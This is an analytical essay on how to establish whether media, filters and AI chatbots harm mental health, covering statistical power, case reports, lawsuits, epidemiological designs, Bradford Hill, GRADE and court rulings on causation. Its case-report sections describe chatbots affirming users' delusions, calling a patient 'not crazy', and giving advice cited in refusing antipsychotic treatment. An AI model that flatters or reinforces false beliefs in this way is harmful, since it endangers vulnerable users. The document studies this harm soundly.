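Ibrahim and colleagues come close to this standard. They report a dated model version and publish their prompts, settings, data and code. With the logs, researchers could give participants' opening messages to a newer model and measure how much its replies differ from those in the trial. This would show whether the tested model still resembles the ones people use, but not how people would respond to the newer model, because their later messages would depend on its replies.

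## Vulnerable people and rare severe harm

Nearly all the trials described so far report averages, and an average can be close to zero while a few people suffer badly. Suppose a chatbot leaves 999 people in every 1,000 unchanged and lowers the mood of the other one by two standard deviations. The average effect is 0.002 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 3.9 million people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) point out in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media* that an average of zero can also hide both harms and benefits if people's responses vary widely.

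Researchers have tried to get behind the average by comparing groups of people and by estimating a separate effect for each person.

### Comparing vulnerable people with others

Idealised pictures plausibly do more harm to people who are already unhappy with their bodies. The reviews by Groesz and by Hausenblas both found larger effects in participants prone to thinking about thinness or at high risk of an eating disorder. But showing that an effect differs between groups takes far more participants than showing that the effect exists.

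*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains why. An interaction is the difference between the effect in one group and the effect in another. Suppose an experiment has N women, half of them vulnerable, and half of each group see thin pictures. If σ is the standard deviation of their ratings, the standard errors are

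- 2σ/√N for the average effect, which compares two halves of the sample
- 4σ/√N for the interaction, which compares four quarters of it

Suppose the pictures lower ratings by 0.375 standard deviations among vulnerable women and 0.225 among the rest. The average effect is 0.30, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two groups, is 0.15. The interaction is half as large as the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio of the interaction to its standard error is a quarter of the ratio for the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction as reliably as the average effect takes 4² = 16 times as many women, or about 5,600 instead of 350. With 350 women, the estimated interaction would be statistically significant about one time in ten, and the significant estimates would be more than three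 times too large on average.

The multiplier depends on how unequal the effects are. If they were 0.45 and 0.15, the experiment would need four times as many women, and if they were 0.60 and zero, 350 would be enough. Someone who believes that thin pictures hurt only vulnerable women can therefore fairly call a multiplier of 16 too pessimistic. But a difference that large should be easy to find, and Price and colleagues, with 690 women, found that low self-esteem did not change the effect.

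These figures also assume that half the women are vulnerable. If only one in ten were, detecting an interaction of 0.15 would take about 15,500 women. The magazine trial, which found harm only among girls who already felt under pressure to be thin, had 219 participants. Even if half of them felt that pressure, a trial that small could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.76 standard deviations or more between the magazine's effects on the two halves.

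Researchers can also divide a sample in many ways, such as by age, weight, self-esteem or perfectionism. If they test ten unrelated divisions and none matters, they still have a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result. Many experimenters also exclude anyone with a recent eating disorder, so they learn little about the people they have most reason to worry about.

### Estimating an effect for each person

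Patti Valkenburg, Ine Beyens and their colleagues in the Netherlands survey the same teenagers many times about their mood and social media use, then estimate the link separately for each one. For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, which appeared in 2020, Beyens and colleagues surveyed them six times a day for a week. After scrolling without posting, 46% felt better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt neither better nor worse.

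A later study, *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Well-Being* (2024), collected 34,930 ratings from 387 teenagers over three weeks, about 90 each. *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects* (Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers, 2024) reports that the average effect of scrolling was zero. About 20% of the teenagers had a negative effect larger than the team's preset threshold, and about 20% had a positive one. The negative effect was statistically significant for 5% of the teenagers. Valkenburg and colleagues argue that 5% of young Americans would be nearly four million people, whom prevention programmes based on the average would miss.

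Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski reanalysed the 2020 data in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research* (2025). The original percentages were based on the best estimate of the effect on each teenager and ignored its margin of error. When Vuorre and colleagues required 95% confidence that an effect was large enough to notice, only one of the 63 teenagers qualified, and that one felt better after scrolling. The results for the other 62 were inconclusive.

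Their second objection is that individual estimates from such a model are pulled towards the average, so they understate how much people differ. The right way to estimate the share of a population is to use the average and spread that the model gives for that population. Here the average was 0.17 points on a seven-point scale and the standard deviation was 0.42. With 0.14 points as the smallest noticeable change,

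share who feel worse = Φ((−0.14 − 0.17) / 0.42) = Φ(−0.74) ≈ 23%

The critics' method therefore gives an estimate more than double the original 10%, but the interval runs from 8% to 39% and the calculation assumes that effects follow a bell curve.

Neither method shows what scrolling caused. A boy may scroll because he is already miserable, and Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media* that depression may shape how teenagers use social media. The 5% figure probably also includes some false positives, because even if scrolling affected nobody, a 95% interval would still produce significant negative results for up to about 2.5% of people.

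The newest study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (2026), followed 479 teenagers for 100 days and reports negative effects on well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends combined for 60% of them. The studies differ in how often they surveyed participants, which questions they used and how they defined an effect, so their figures of 10%, 20% and 60% cannot yet be used to estimate how many people are affected nationally.

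Researchers could identify people with large responses by randomising within each person. For example, they could pick at random which 50 of 100 days a teenager spends without an app. The estimated effect for that teenager would have a standard error of about 0.2 standard deviations of their daily mood, so only effects above about 0.56 standard deviations would be easy to detect. The same design could test AI companions.

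### Harms too rare for a trial

Person-by-person estimates don't help with harm that strikes one person in several thousand, because a study of a few hundred people will probably not include anyone who suffers it. When no case occurs among n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who hear of operations with no complications. It comes from finding the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

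(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

In one trial, 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI for either one day or fourteen. If none of them had a psychotic episode, meaning a loss of contact with reality, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate would be about 3/625 = 0.48%, or 1 in 208. For the 319 people who went back to AI after one day, it would be 1 in 106. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, 94% of trials with 625 people would have no cases, but a service with 100 million users would have 10,000.

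A trial also has to show that the chatbot raises the rate. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 would have an episode without it and 2 in 10,000 with it. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the number needed in each group is

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The two groups together would have 470,000 people, about 13 times as many as the Facebook and Instagram trial. Researchers would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

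A trial of people at higher risk needs far fewer participants. If the rate without a chatbot were 1 in 100, detecting a doubling would take about 2,300 people per group. Ethics committees would rarely let researchers assign such people to use chatbots more, but they might let them assign people to use chatbots less. A company could easily reach 235,000 people per group by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model. But it sees users' conversations, not their hospital admissions, so it would need to link the two.

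### Case reports of delusions

Trials cannot study these harms, so most of what doctors know about them comes from individual patients. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman, "Ms. A", who had never had psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left a digital version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and she was not crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him. The delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication.

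Ms. A also had a mood disorder, took prescription stimulants and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Three months later, after resuming intensive chatbot use, she fell ill again. This resembles a pattern that drug safety specialists watch for closely, in which a side effect stops when a patient comes off a drug and returns when they restart it. But she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and slept badly while travelling, so the chatbot can't be isolated as the cause of the relapse. Pierre and colleagues add that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, though they still conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped the first set to form.

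Other cases have similar complications:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, treated a man who had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. ChatGPT affirmed his grandiose beliefs and played down the possibility of mania. They call its contribution to his illness speculative and the drugs the more likely cause.
- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a probable viral infection, had not slept for a week, drank highly caffeinated drinks and had a family history of mood disorders. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder.
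- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old man who was already in treatment for psychosis. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot after six weeks of medication had brought little improvement.

The man in the second case refused an antipsychotic and gave the chatbot's advice as one reason. His stated reason is better evidence of influence than the timing of his delusions, because the transcript contains the advice he cited. A chatbot could do harm by delaying treatment even if it played no part in causing the illness.

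In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of Ms. A's doctors, describes three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, like the showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. It may trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may bring on illness sooner, or make it more severe, in people who would have fallen ill anyway. It is rarely possible to tell which applies from a single case. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, therefore treats the reports as a source of hypotheses.

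There is little research beyond individual cases. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. The seventh tested chatbots with simulated users and found that the chatbots reinforced delusions to varying degrees, especially when the delusions were only implied. Because the users were simulated, the study cannot show how chatbots' replies affect what patients believe.

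The largest collection of cases comes from Denmark, where researchers searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "ChatGPT", including misspellings. According to PsyPost's *New research links use of ChatGPT to worsened psychiatric symptoms*, they found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 of the patients, including 11 whose delusions got worse.

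Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives about 1 in 1,400, but this is not a rate of harm. Clinicians record chatbot use only if they ask or the patient mentions it, so the count probably misses cases. It may also include patients who would have got worse anyway, and nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used chatbots. The team says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the study doesn't document a direct causal link. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led it, still thinks that doctors know enough to urge caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That advice is reasonable because patients lose little by following it. But an AI-generated entry in an incident database, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), says that chatbot use "directly led" to harm. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database will repeat that error.

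### Lawsuits and companies' own counts

In November 2025, people filed seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. More followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In June, according to *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026), another parent alleged that ChatGPT had not done enough to prevent a child's suicide. In October the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. None of these cases seems to have reached a verdict. Families have also sued Character.AI over the deaths of teenagers, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle several of those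 suits, which ends them without a finding on what caused the deaths.

The allegations imply different comparisons. Claiming that a chatbot did too little to prevent a death means comparing it with a safer chatbot, while claiming that it drove someone to suicide may mean comparing it with no chatbot at all. The same person could have survived with a safer chatbot but died without any chatbot.

Lawsuits can reveal chat logs that would otherwise stay private, but they can't show how often chatbots contribute to deaths. Suppose 800 million people use a service every week and die by suicide at 10 per 100,000 a year, roughly the global rate. About 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the service had no influence on anyone, and some would have discussed their distress with it shortly before. Conversations that help people through a crisis don't lead to lawsuits, so a count of deaths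 alone can't give the net effect.

Companies can count distress among all their users. Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania each week. That implies about 800 million users. To know how many of these cases ChatGPT caused, researchers would also need the rate among comparable people who don't use it:

excess cases = (rate among users − rate among comparable non-users) × number of users

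If the rate among comparable non-users were also 0.07%, there would be no excess. If it were 0.05%, the excess would be 0.0002 × 800 million = 160,000 people a week. OpenAI can't calculate the non-user rate from its own data, because it has no conversations from people who don't use ChatGPT.

Automated detection adds errors. If 0.03% of users have these symptoms, and the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.074% of users, and about two-thirds of those would be false alarms. The count would be more useful for comparing model versions. If a company randomly assigned users to two versions and one group showed more signs of mania, the difference between the versions would be the likely cause.

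### How drug safety handles rare harm

Drug trials have the same problem. A trial with 3,000 patients will usually miss a side effect that affects 1 in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting evidence after a drug goes on sale.

Drug safety monitoring starts with spontaneous reports, in which doctors and patients notify the authorities of suspected side effects. Nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble or had trouble and didn't report it, so analysts check whether one kind of report makes up an unusually large share of a drug's total. If 4% of reports about one drug mention delusions, against 1% for other drugs, the ratio of 4 is a reason to investigate. News coverage can produce the same ratio by prompting people to report.

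Chatbots have no established equivalent. Psychiatric Times (2025) complained that companies do not carefully monitor or openly report harmful effects. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. Difficulty controlling use was the most common theme. The posts can suggest what to look for, but they can't be used to estimate how common addiction is, because people who join a chatbot addiction forum aren't representative of chatbot users.

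A case-control study starts with people who have had the harm, finds similar people who haven't, and compares their earlier exposure. Suppose 40% of patients with a first psychotic episode had used chatbots heavily in the previous month, against 25% of the controls. The odds ratio is (40/60) / (25/75) = 2. Detecting this difference would take only about 150 patients and 150 controls, because the researchers start with the rare cases instead of waiting for them to occur. But because chatbot use isn't randomly assigned, loneliness or sleeplessness could lead to both the use and the episode.

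A registry enrols everyone with a particular exposure or condition and follows them. A clinic for first episodes of psychosis could ask every new patient the same questions about chatbot use, then record relapses. Standard questions would remove much of the weakness in the Danish research, which relied on what clinicians happened to write down.

### A case-crossover study of chat logs

In a case-crossover study, researchers compare each patient's exposure just before the harm with the same patient's exposure during an earlier period. Epidemiologists have used this design to study whether brief exposures, such as heavy exertion, can trigger heart attacks.

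For chatbots, researchers might define exposure as more than two hours of conversation after midnight on at least two nights in a week. They would take the week before each patient's first symptoms and compare it with a week a month earlier. Suppose 200 patients gave these results:

| | Exposed a month earlier | Not exposed a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed in the week before symptoms | 50 | 40 |
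| Not exposed in the week before symptoms | 20 | 90 |

The 140 patients whose exposure was the same in both weeks provide no information about timing. Of the other 60, 40 were exposed only in the week just before their symptoms and 20 only in the earlier week, so the odds ratio is 40/20 = 2.

Genes, family history and long-standing loneliness can't explain this result, because they are the same in both weeks, but things that change from week to week still can, such as a bereavement, a new prescription or a run of sleepless nights. Early mania is the hardest problem, because it can keep someone up all night talking to a chatbot before anyone notices the illness. Researchers could leave out the last few days before the first recorded symptom and check whether other late-night phone use rose as much as chatbot use. If it did, the link is probably not specific to the chatbot. The chatbot may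 also have caused the lost sleep, in which case adjusting for sleep would remove part of the harm from the estimate. The 13-year-old girl recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to hers.

The design also works poorly for slow effects. The girl's messages began three months before she reached hospital, so a comparison week one month earlier would count as exposed too. If chatbot use is growing everywhere, the later week will show more use even if chatbots do no harm. Comparing the same two weeks in people who stayed well would correct for that growth.

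The study would need:

- the date of the first symptoms from clinical records, because the date of admission may be weeks later
- complete, time-stamped logs from all of a patient's accounts, including the chatbot's replies and the model version
- records of sleep, drug use and changes in medication
- every eligible patient at the participating clinics, whether or not anyone suspects a chatbot

Complete chat logs matter. Shah and Morrin, for example, couldn't tell whether their patient had asked for a supportive style in a separate chat. If the logs included the replies, researchers could also test whether affirming answers precede symptoms more often than challenging ones do.

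Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to López González. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 237 of 1,131 Character.AI users shared their chat histories. If patients agreed at the same rate, researchers would have to ask about 950 of them to get 200 sets of logs, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

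Model updates offer a further check because their timing does not depend on any patient's illness. Ms. A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate" than GPT-4o. If hospital admissions for psychosis fell among users after an update like that, but not among non-users, early symptoms would be unlikely to explain the difference.

### When vulnerable people seek out chatbots

Sceptics point out that people who are already vulnerable may be more likely to use chatbots heavily. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to a chatbot for company, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's patient was already ill when he turned to one.

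Selection of this kind can produce a large difference by itself. Suppose 1% of people are vulnerable, and 20% of them use chatbots heavily, compared with 5% of other people. Suppose also that 2% of vulnerable people have a psychotic episode each year, that nobody else does, and that chatbots have no effect. Heavy users would still have episodes at about 4.6 times the rate of people who aren't heavy users. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show that chatbots cause psychosis.

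The reply is that making an existing condition worse is also harm. If heavy use in the example raised a vulnerable person's yearly risk from 2% to 3%, the ratio would rise from 4.6 to 6.9. Most of that ratio would still reflect selection, but a third of the episodes among heavy users would not have happened without the chatbot. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man who already had bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with a chatbot's flattery and false statements, a mechanism that fits both sides of the argument.

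I think both points are right, and worsening is also easier to test than new illness, because relapses are much more common than first episodes. If 25% of patients relapsed within a year under ordinary care and 20% did with less chatbot use, a trial would need about 1,100 patients per group to detect the difference. Shah and Morrin's patient had a care plan that said "no ChatGPT". Researchers could offer such a plan to a random half of patients who already use chatbots heavily and compare relapse rates between the two halves.

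## Standards of evidence for saying that an output caused harm

Doctors and juries already have to say whether a chatbot or an app harmed someone, and they can't wait for registries or relapse trials. Epidemiologists had the same problem with smoking. They couldn't randomly assign people to smoke for decades, so they had to judge causes from imperfect evidence, and their methods can be applied to generated content.

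### Hill's nine considerations

In *The Environment and disease* (1965), the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill named nine things to consider before treating an association as a cause. He did not mean them as a checklist with a pass mark. He called them "viewpoints" and said that no significance test can answer whether an association is causal (quoted in Thomley, *Bradford Hill Criteria*). A close colleague of his called them an "aid to thought" (cited in Lucas and McMichael, *Association or causation*).

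Two claims from earlier sections fare very differently:

| Consideration | Idealised images lower momentary body satisfaction | Chatbot use causes delusions in some users |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: how large is the association? | Small, about 0.3 standard deviations before any correction | Unknown, because nobody has the rate among comparable non-users |
| Consistency: do different researchers find it in different places? | Mostly, in several countries and with several kinds of picture | Reports come from more than one country, but doctors write up cases because they already suspect the chatbot |
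| Specificity: does the exposure go with a particular outcome? | Partly, since body image changes more than self-esteem or well-being | Hardly, since drugs, mania and lack of sleep can also bring on delusions |
| Temporality: does the exposure come first? | Yes, by design | Often unclear, since early mania can lead to heavy use |
| Gradient: does more exposure do more harm? | No, longer exposure tended to go with smaller effects | Unknown, since heavy use may be a symptom |
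| Plausibility: is there a credible mechanism? | Yes, social comparison | Yes, chatbots sometimes affirm false beliefs |
| Coherence: does it fit what else is known? | Partly, since a week of mildly thin pictures did not lower satisfaction | Untested against rates of psychosis in the population |
| Experiment: does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Yes, in dozens of randomised experiments | No experiment; one patient relapsed after resuming use but had also changed her medication |
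| Analogy: do similar exposures do similar harm? | Yes, seeing other people's successes also lowers mood | Perhaps, since two people who live closely together can come to share a delusion |

Adding up the favourable rows would be a mistake because some matter far more than others. The claim about images rests mainly on the experiments, which also establish whether the exposure or the effect came first. The lack of a dose-response gradient counts against the claim, but less than it would for a poison, because a woman who has already lowered her rating of herself may have little room to lower it further within ten minutes.

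The claim about delusions rests mostly on plausibility, which is weak support by itself. People can think of a believable mechanism for almost any suspected harm, and Hill himself pointed out that what seems plausible depends on the knowledge of the day.

### Rating certainty with GRADE

Medical guideline writers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which, unlike Hill's list, has a scale. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem with risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness (evidence about different people, exposures or outcomes), imprecision or publication bias. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the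 effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely confounders would have hidden it. An effect usually counts as large if it at least doubles the risk, and a fivefold increase can raise the rating by two levels.

The images claim starts at high and goes through the five problems like this:

- **Risk of bias.** Participants see the pictures, can guess the hypothesis and report the outcome themselves. This costs one level.
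- **Inconsistency.** The reviews disagree about the size of the effect much more than about its direction, so the claim that ratings fall loses nothing.
- **Indirectness.** Most participants were young women without a recent eating disorder. The claim loses nothing for them, but it would lose a level for men or for patients.
- **Imprecision.** The interval from the largest social media review is narrow enough.
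- **Publication bias.** This depends on whether the claim is that ratings fall at all or that they fall by about 0.3.

That distinction matters because publication bias can double the apparent size of a real effect much more easily than it can create the appearance of an effect where none exists. In the earlier example of experiments with 50 women per group, a true effect of 0.15 could look like 0.3 if journals favoured significant results about tenfold. If the true effect were zero, they would need to favour them about seventyfold. Selective reporting inside studies would lower both figures, but doubling a real effect would still be much easier. So the certainty that idealised images lower momentary ratings is moderate, and the certainty that they lower them by about 0.3 is low.

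Generated pictures of other people deserve nearly the same rating, because viewers who can't tell them from photographs should react the same way. Beauty filters deserve a lower rating, since the evidence on them comes from a few small studies. Conversations need a separate rating, because the picture experiments provide almost no evidence about them.

The delusions claim starts with a rating of low because all the evidence is observational. The rating then falls to very low because case reports have no comparison group and doctors rarely publish cases of patients who used chatbots heavily and stayed well. Nothing raises it again. Even a survey finding that heavy users had psychotic episodes at more than twice the normal rate would not be enough to raise it, because selection alone produced a ratio of 4.6 in the earlier example.

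The claim may be true even though its certainty is very low. Because it is limited to "some users", it requires only one true case among hundreds of millions of people, and it would be surprising if there were none. But the evidence can't establish how often this happens or support a confident verdict on any particular patient. The claim that chatbots sometimes worsen an existing illness or delay its treatment has slightly stronger support, because of the patient who cited a chatbot's advice when he refused an antipsychotic.

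### What a court asks

Courts divide the question of cause in two, and the jury decides after hearing expert testimony on each part. An expert on general causation testifies that an exposure can cause a type of harm in some population. An expert on specific causation, who knows the plaintiff's history, testifies about whether the exposure harmed that person.

In a US civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. If the only evidence is how often exposed and unexposed people fall ill, the calculation is

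probability that the exposure caused a given case = (R − 1) / R

where R is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. The result passes 50% only when R is above 2. In the earlier example, where heavy chatbot use raised a vulnerable person's yearly risk of psychosis from 2% to 3%, R is 1.5 and the probability is one third. On these figures alone, every heavy user who fell ill would lose, including the third who could rightly blame the chatbot.

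Facts about the individual can change the probability that a chatbot caused their illness. Chat logs showing that a delusion first appeared in the chatbot's replies would raise it, and a new stimulant prescription would lower it. The formula also leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but became ill sooner because of the chatbot.

A journal's usual threshold, p below 0.05, limits how often researchers would report an effect if there were none, which is different from the probability that the effect is real. An experiment with p = 0.10 would normally be recorded as a null result. But if jurors began by thinking that no effect and an effect of exactly the measured size were equally likely, the result would favour the effect by nearly 4 to 1, making it about 80% probable. That is the most favourable case for the plaintiff, but it shows how a finding can miss a journal's threshold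 and still count in court. Jurors also have to reach an answer with the evidence they have, even when researchers would leave the question open.

A law that restricts speech also needs stronger evidence of harm than a claim for damages does. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies did not prove that the games made children aggressive.

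### How judges screen the experts

*Social Media Cases* (2025), a Los Angeles Superior Court ruling in lawsuits by young people against Meta, Snap, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, gives the fullest account of how these rules apply to media harm. The companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. She allowed ten (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*) but barred some from discussing what the companies knew or intended.

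Under California law, a judge excludes an expert's opinion if it rests on unsuitable material, doesn't follow from that material, or is speculative. She looks at the method and leaves the conclusion to the jury. Kuhl relied on two earlier cases that show how wide the gap between data and opinion can be:

- A railway worker's son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's lymphoma. No published study had established that link, and the trial judge excluded his experts. An appeal court reversed this, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose their day in court because the research is unfinished.
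- A plaintiff's expert blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure on the strength of one randomised trial. The trial's researchers had warned that the finding might be a false positive from testing many outcomes, and the expert admitted that it could be chance. He had also ignored other human studies that found no link. The courts excluded him.

Someone would be close to the second expert's position if they testified that ordinary AI use causes loneliness and cited only the trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks.

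Kuhl excluded one expert, Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people for self-harm and had sat on Meta's expert panel on suicide. Rubaek would have testified about beauty filters and other features. Kuhl found that Rubaek had not systematically reviewed the research and had no reliable method for generalizing from her patients. By the same reasoning, a psychiatrist who had treated several patients with chatbot-related delusions could describe those patients, but would need more than clinical experience to tell a jury that chatbots cause psychosis.

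Ten experts met this standard with evidence that many researchers dispute. One of them, the psychologist Eva Telzer, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the associations between social media and adolescent well-being "inconclusive", yet told the court that research now showed causal links with depression. Judge Kuhl left that inconsistency for cross-examination. Jean Twenge, who first learned of Hill's criteria from another expert's blog post, concluded that social media meets all nine. The companies also objected that some experts had run a single Bradford Hill analysis for a range of disorders. A federal judge had rejected that approach in a case about paracetamol, autism and ADHD, but Kuhl accepted it because these plaintiffs alleged many different harms. A reviewer using GRADE would have to assess each harm separately, since evidence about low mood doesn't transfer to eating disorders.

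Kuhl's reasoning about content is the weakest part of the ruling. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs had to blame design features such as endless scrolling. Most of the studies measured time spent or frequency of use, not what people saw. Kuhl wrote that this tends to suggest that the harm is independent of content, but a study that never measured content can't rule it out as the cause. If pictures of thin women caused all the harm, people who scrolled longer would still see more of them and feel worse. Kara Bagot, another of the experts, could not name a study that showed people the same content with different features. The question also matters for generated content, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, and courts may not protect them as they do users' posts.

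Federal judges apply Rule 702, which since 2023 has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. The Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the parallel federal cases, excluded three opinions from two of the companies' experts, so the jury would not hear testimony that social media isn't harmful to children. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) criticises her decision to admit much of the plaintiffs' evidence, arguing that she left to the jury questions of reliability that the rule assigns to the judge. The firm writes for defence lawyers, but its objection that the plaintiffs' experts extrapolated from general research to particular features is a fair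 scientific criticism, whatever its legal merit.

### What the verdicts established

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). The jurors thought negligent design had "substantially contributed" to the harm (Daily Journal, *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*, 2026), wording that allows for other causes. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

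The verdict concerns one woman, and other jurors could reach a different conclusion about someone with a different history, especially since Kuhl has allowed the companies to present evidence of other causes, such as sexual assault, according to the Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026).

The largest payments are even weaker evidence of cause. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect children from predators (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, which ended a federal trial before any decision (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*, 2026). In November, Snap settled with two teenagers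 who blamed its app for depression, anxiety and eating disorders (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The other companies had already settled, so no jury will rule on the teenagers' claims.

A court may not need scientific evidence for some claims. Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress* reports that, before her 2025 ruling, Judge Kuhl asked whether users themselves could testify that social media had caused them distress. A federal court had said that patients could not testify that the cholesterol drug Lipitor gave them diabetes, but California juries can award damages for emotional distress without hearing an expert. A jury could therefore find that a chatbot distressed one person before any study had shown that chatbots can distress people in general.

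### A minimum standard for each claim

Claims outside court need a standard that doesn't depend on which jury hears them. For nearly all such claims, researchers should preregister their hypotheses, main outcome and smallest effect of interest. They should also use an active comparison, one that takes up similar time and attention, and record the exact model version and settings. For anything beyond momentary ratings, independent researchers also need access to company data.

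The litigation shows why the last requirement matters. Law360 reported that in February 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to redo its figures on how long people use Instagram and Facebook, after state attorneys general argued that the company had skewed them downwards. Plaintiffs' experts could also read internal company research that academics rarely see. But trials are a poor way to get open data, because companies ask courts to seal much of what they hand over.

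| Claim | Design | Outcome | Comparison | Size of effect | Replication | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure shifts a momentary rating | Randomised experiment with ratings before and after | State measure | Neutral content, plus human-made content that is otherwise the same | At least 0.15 standard deviations | One multi-site study with about 700 people per group | Many experiments with photographs; a few small ones with generated images |
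| The shift lasts | Randomised trial over weeks, with a follow-up months later | Trait measure | Usual use, or another app or activity | At least 0.1 at follow-up | A second trial by a separate team | Null results for a week of pictures and a magazine subscription; no long trial of filters |
| It leads to a disorder or harmful behaviour | Trial in people at higher risk, or case-control and case-crossover studies if the harm is rare | Diagnosis by a clinician who doesn't know the exposure | Similar people with less exposure, or the same person earlier | An increase that clinicians set in advance; at least a doubling if nobody randomised the exposure | Two designs with different weaknesses | Surveys, case reports and one search of Danish health records |
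| It harmed this person | Evidence for the general claim, plus full logs and medical history | Dated onset of this person's condition | What would probably have happened to this person otherwise | Probability above 50% | Separate reviews of the same records by independent clinicians | Case reports; a verdict on platform design, none on a chatbot |
| It explains a population trend | Staggered release across places or groups | Diagnoses recorded in the same way throughout | Places or groups that got it later | Large enough to account for a stated share of the trend | A second country | A disputed study of Facebook's early growth; nothing for generated content |

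The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.15 are proposals. Researchers could instead set thresholds by asking participants whether they noticed any change, as Anvari and Lakens did for mood.

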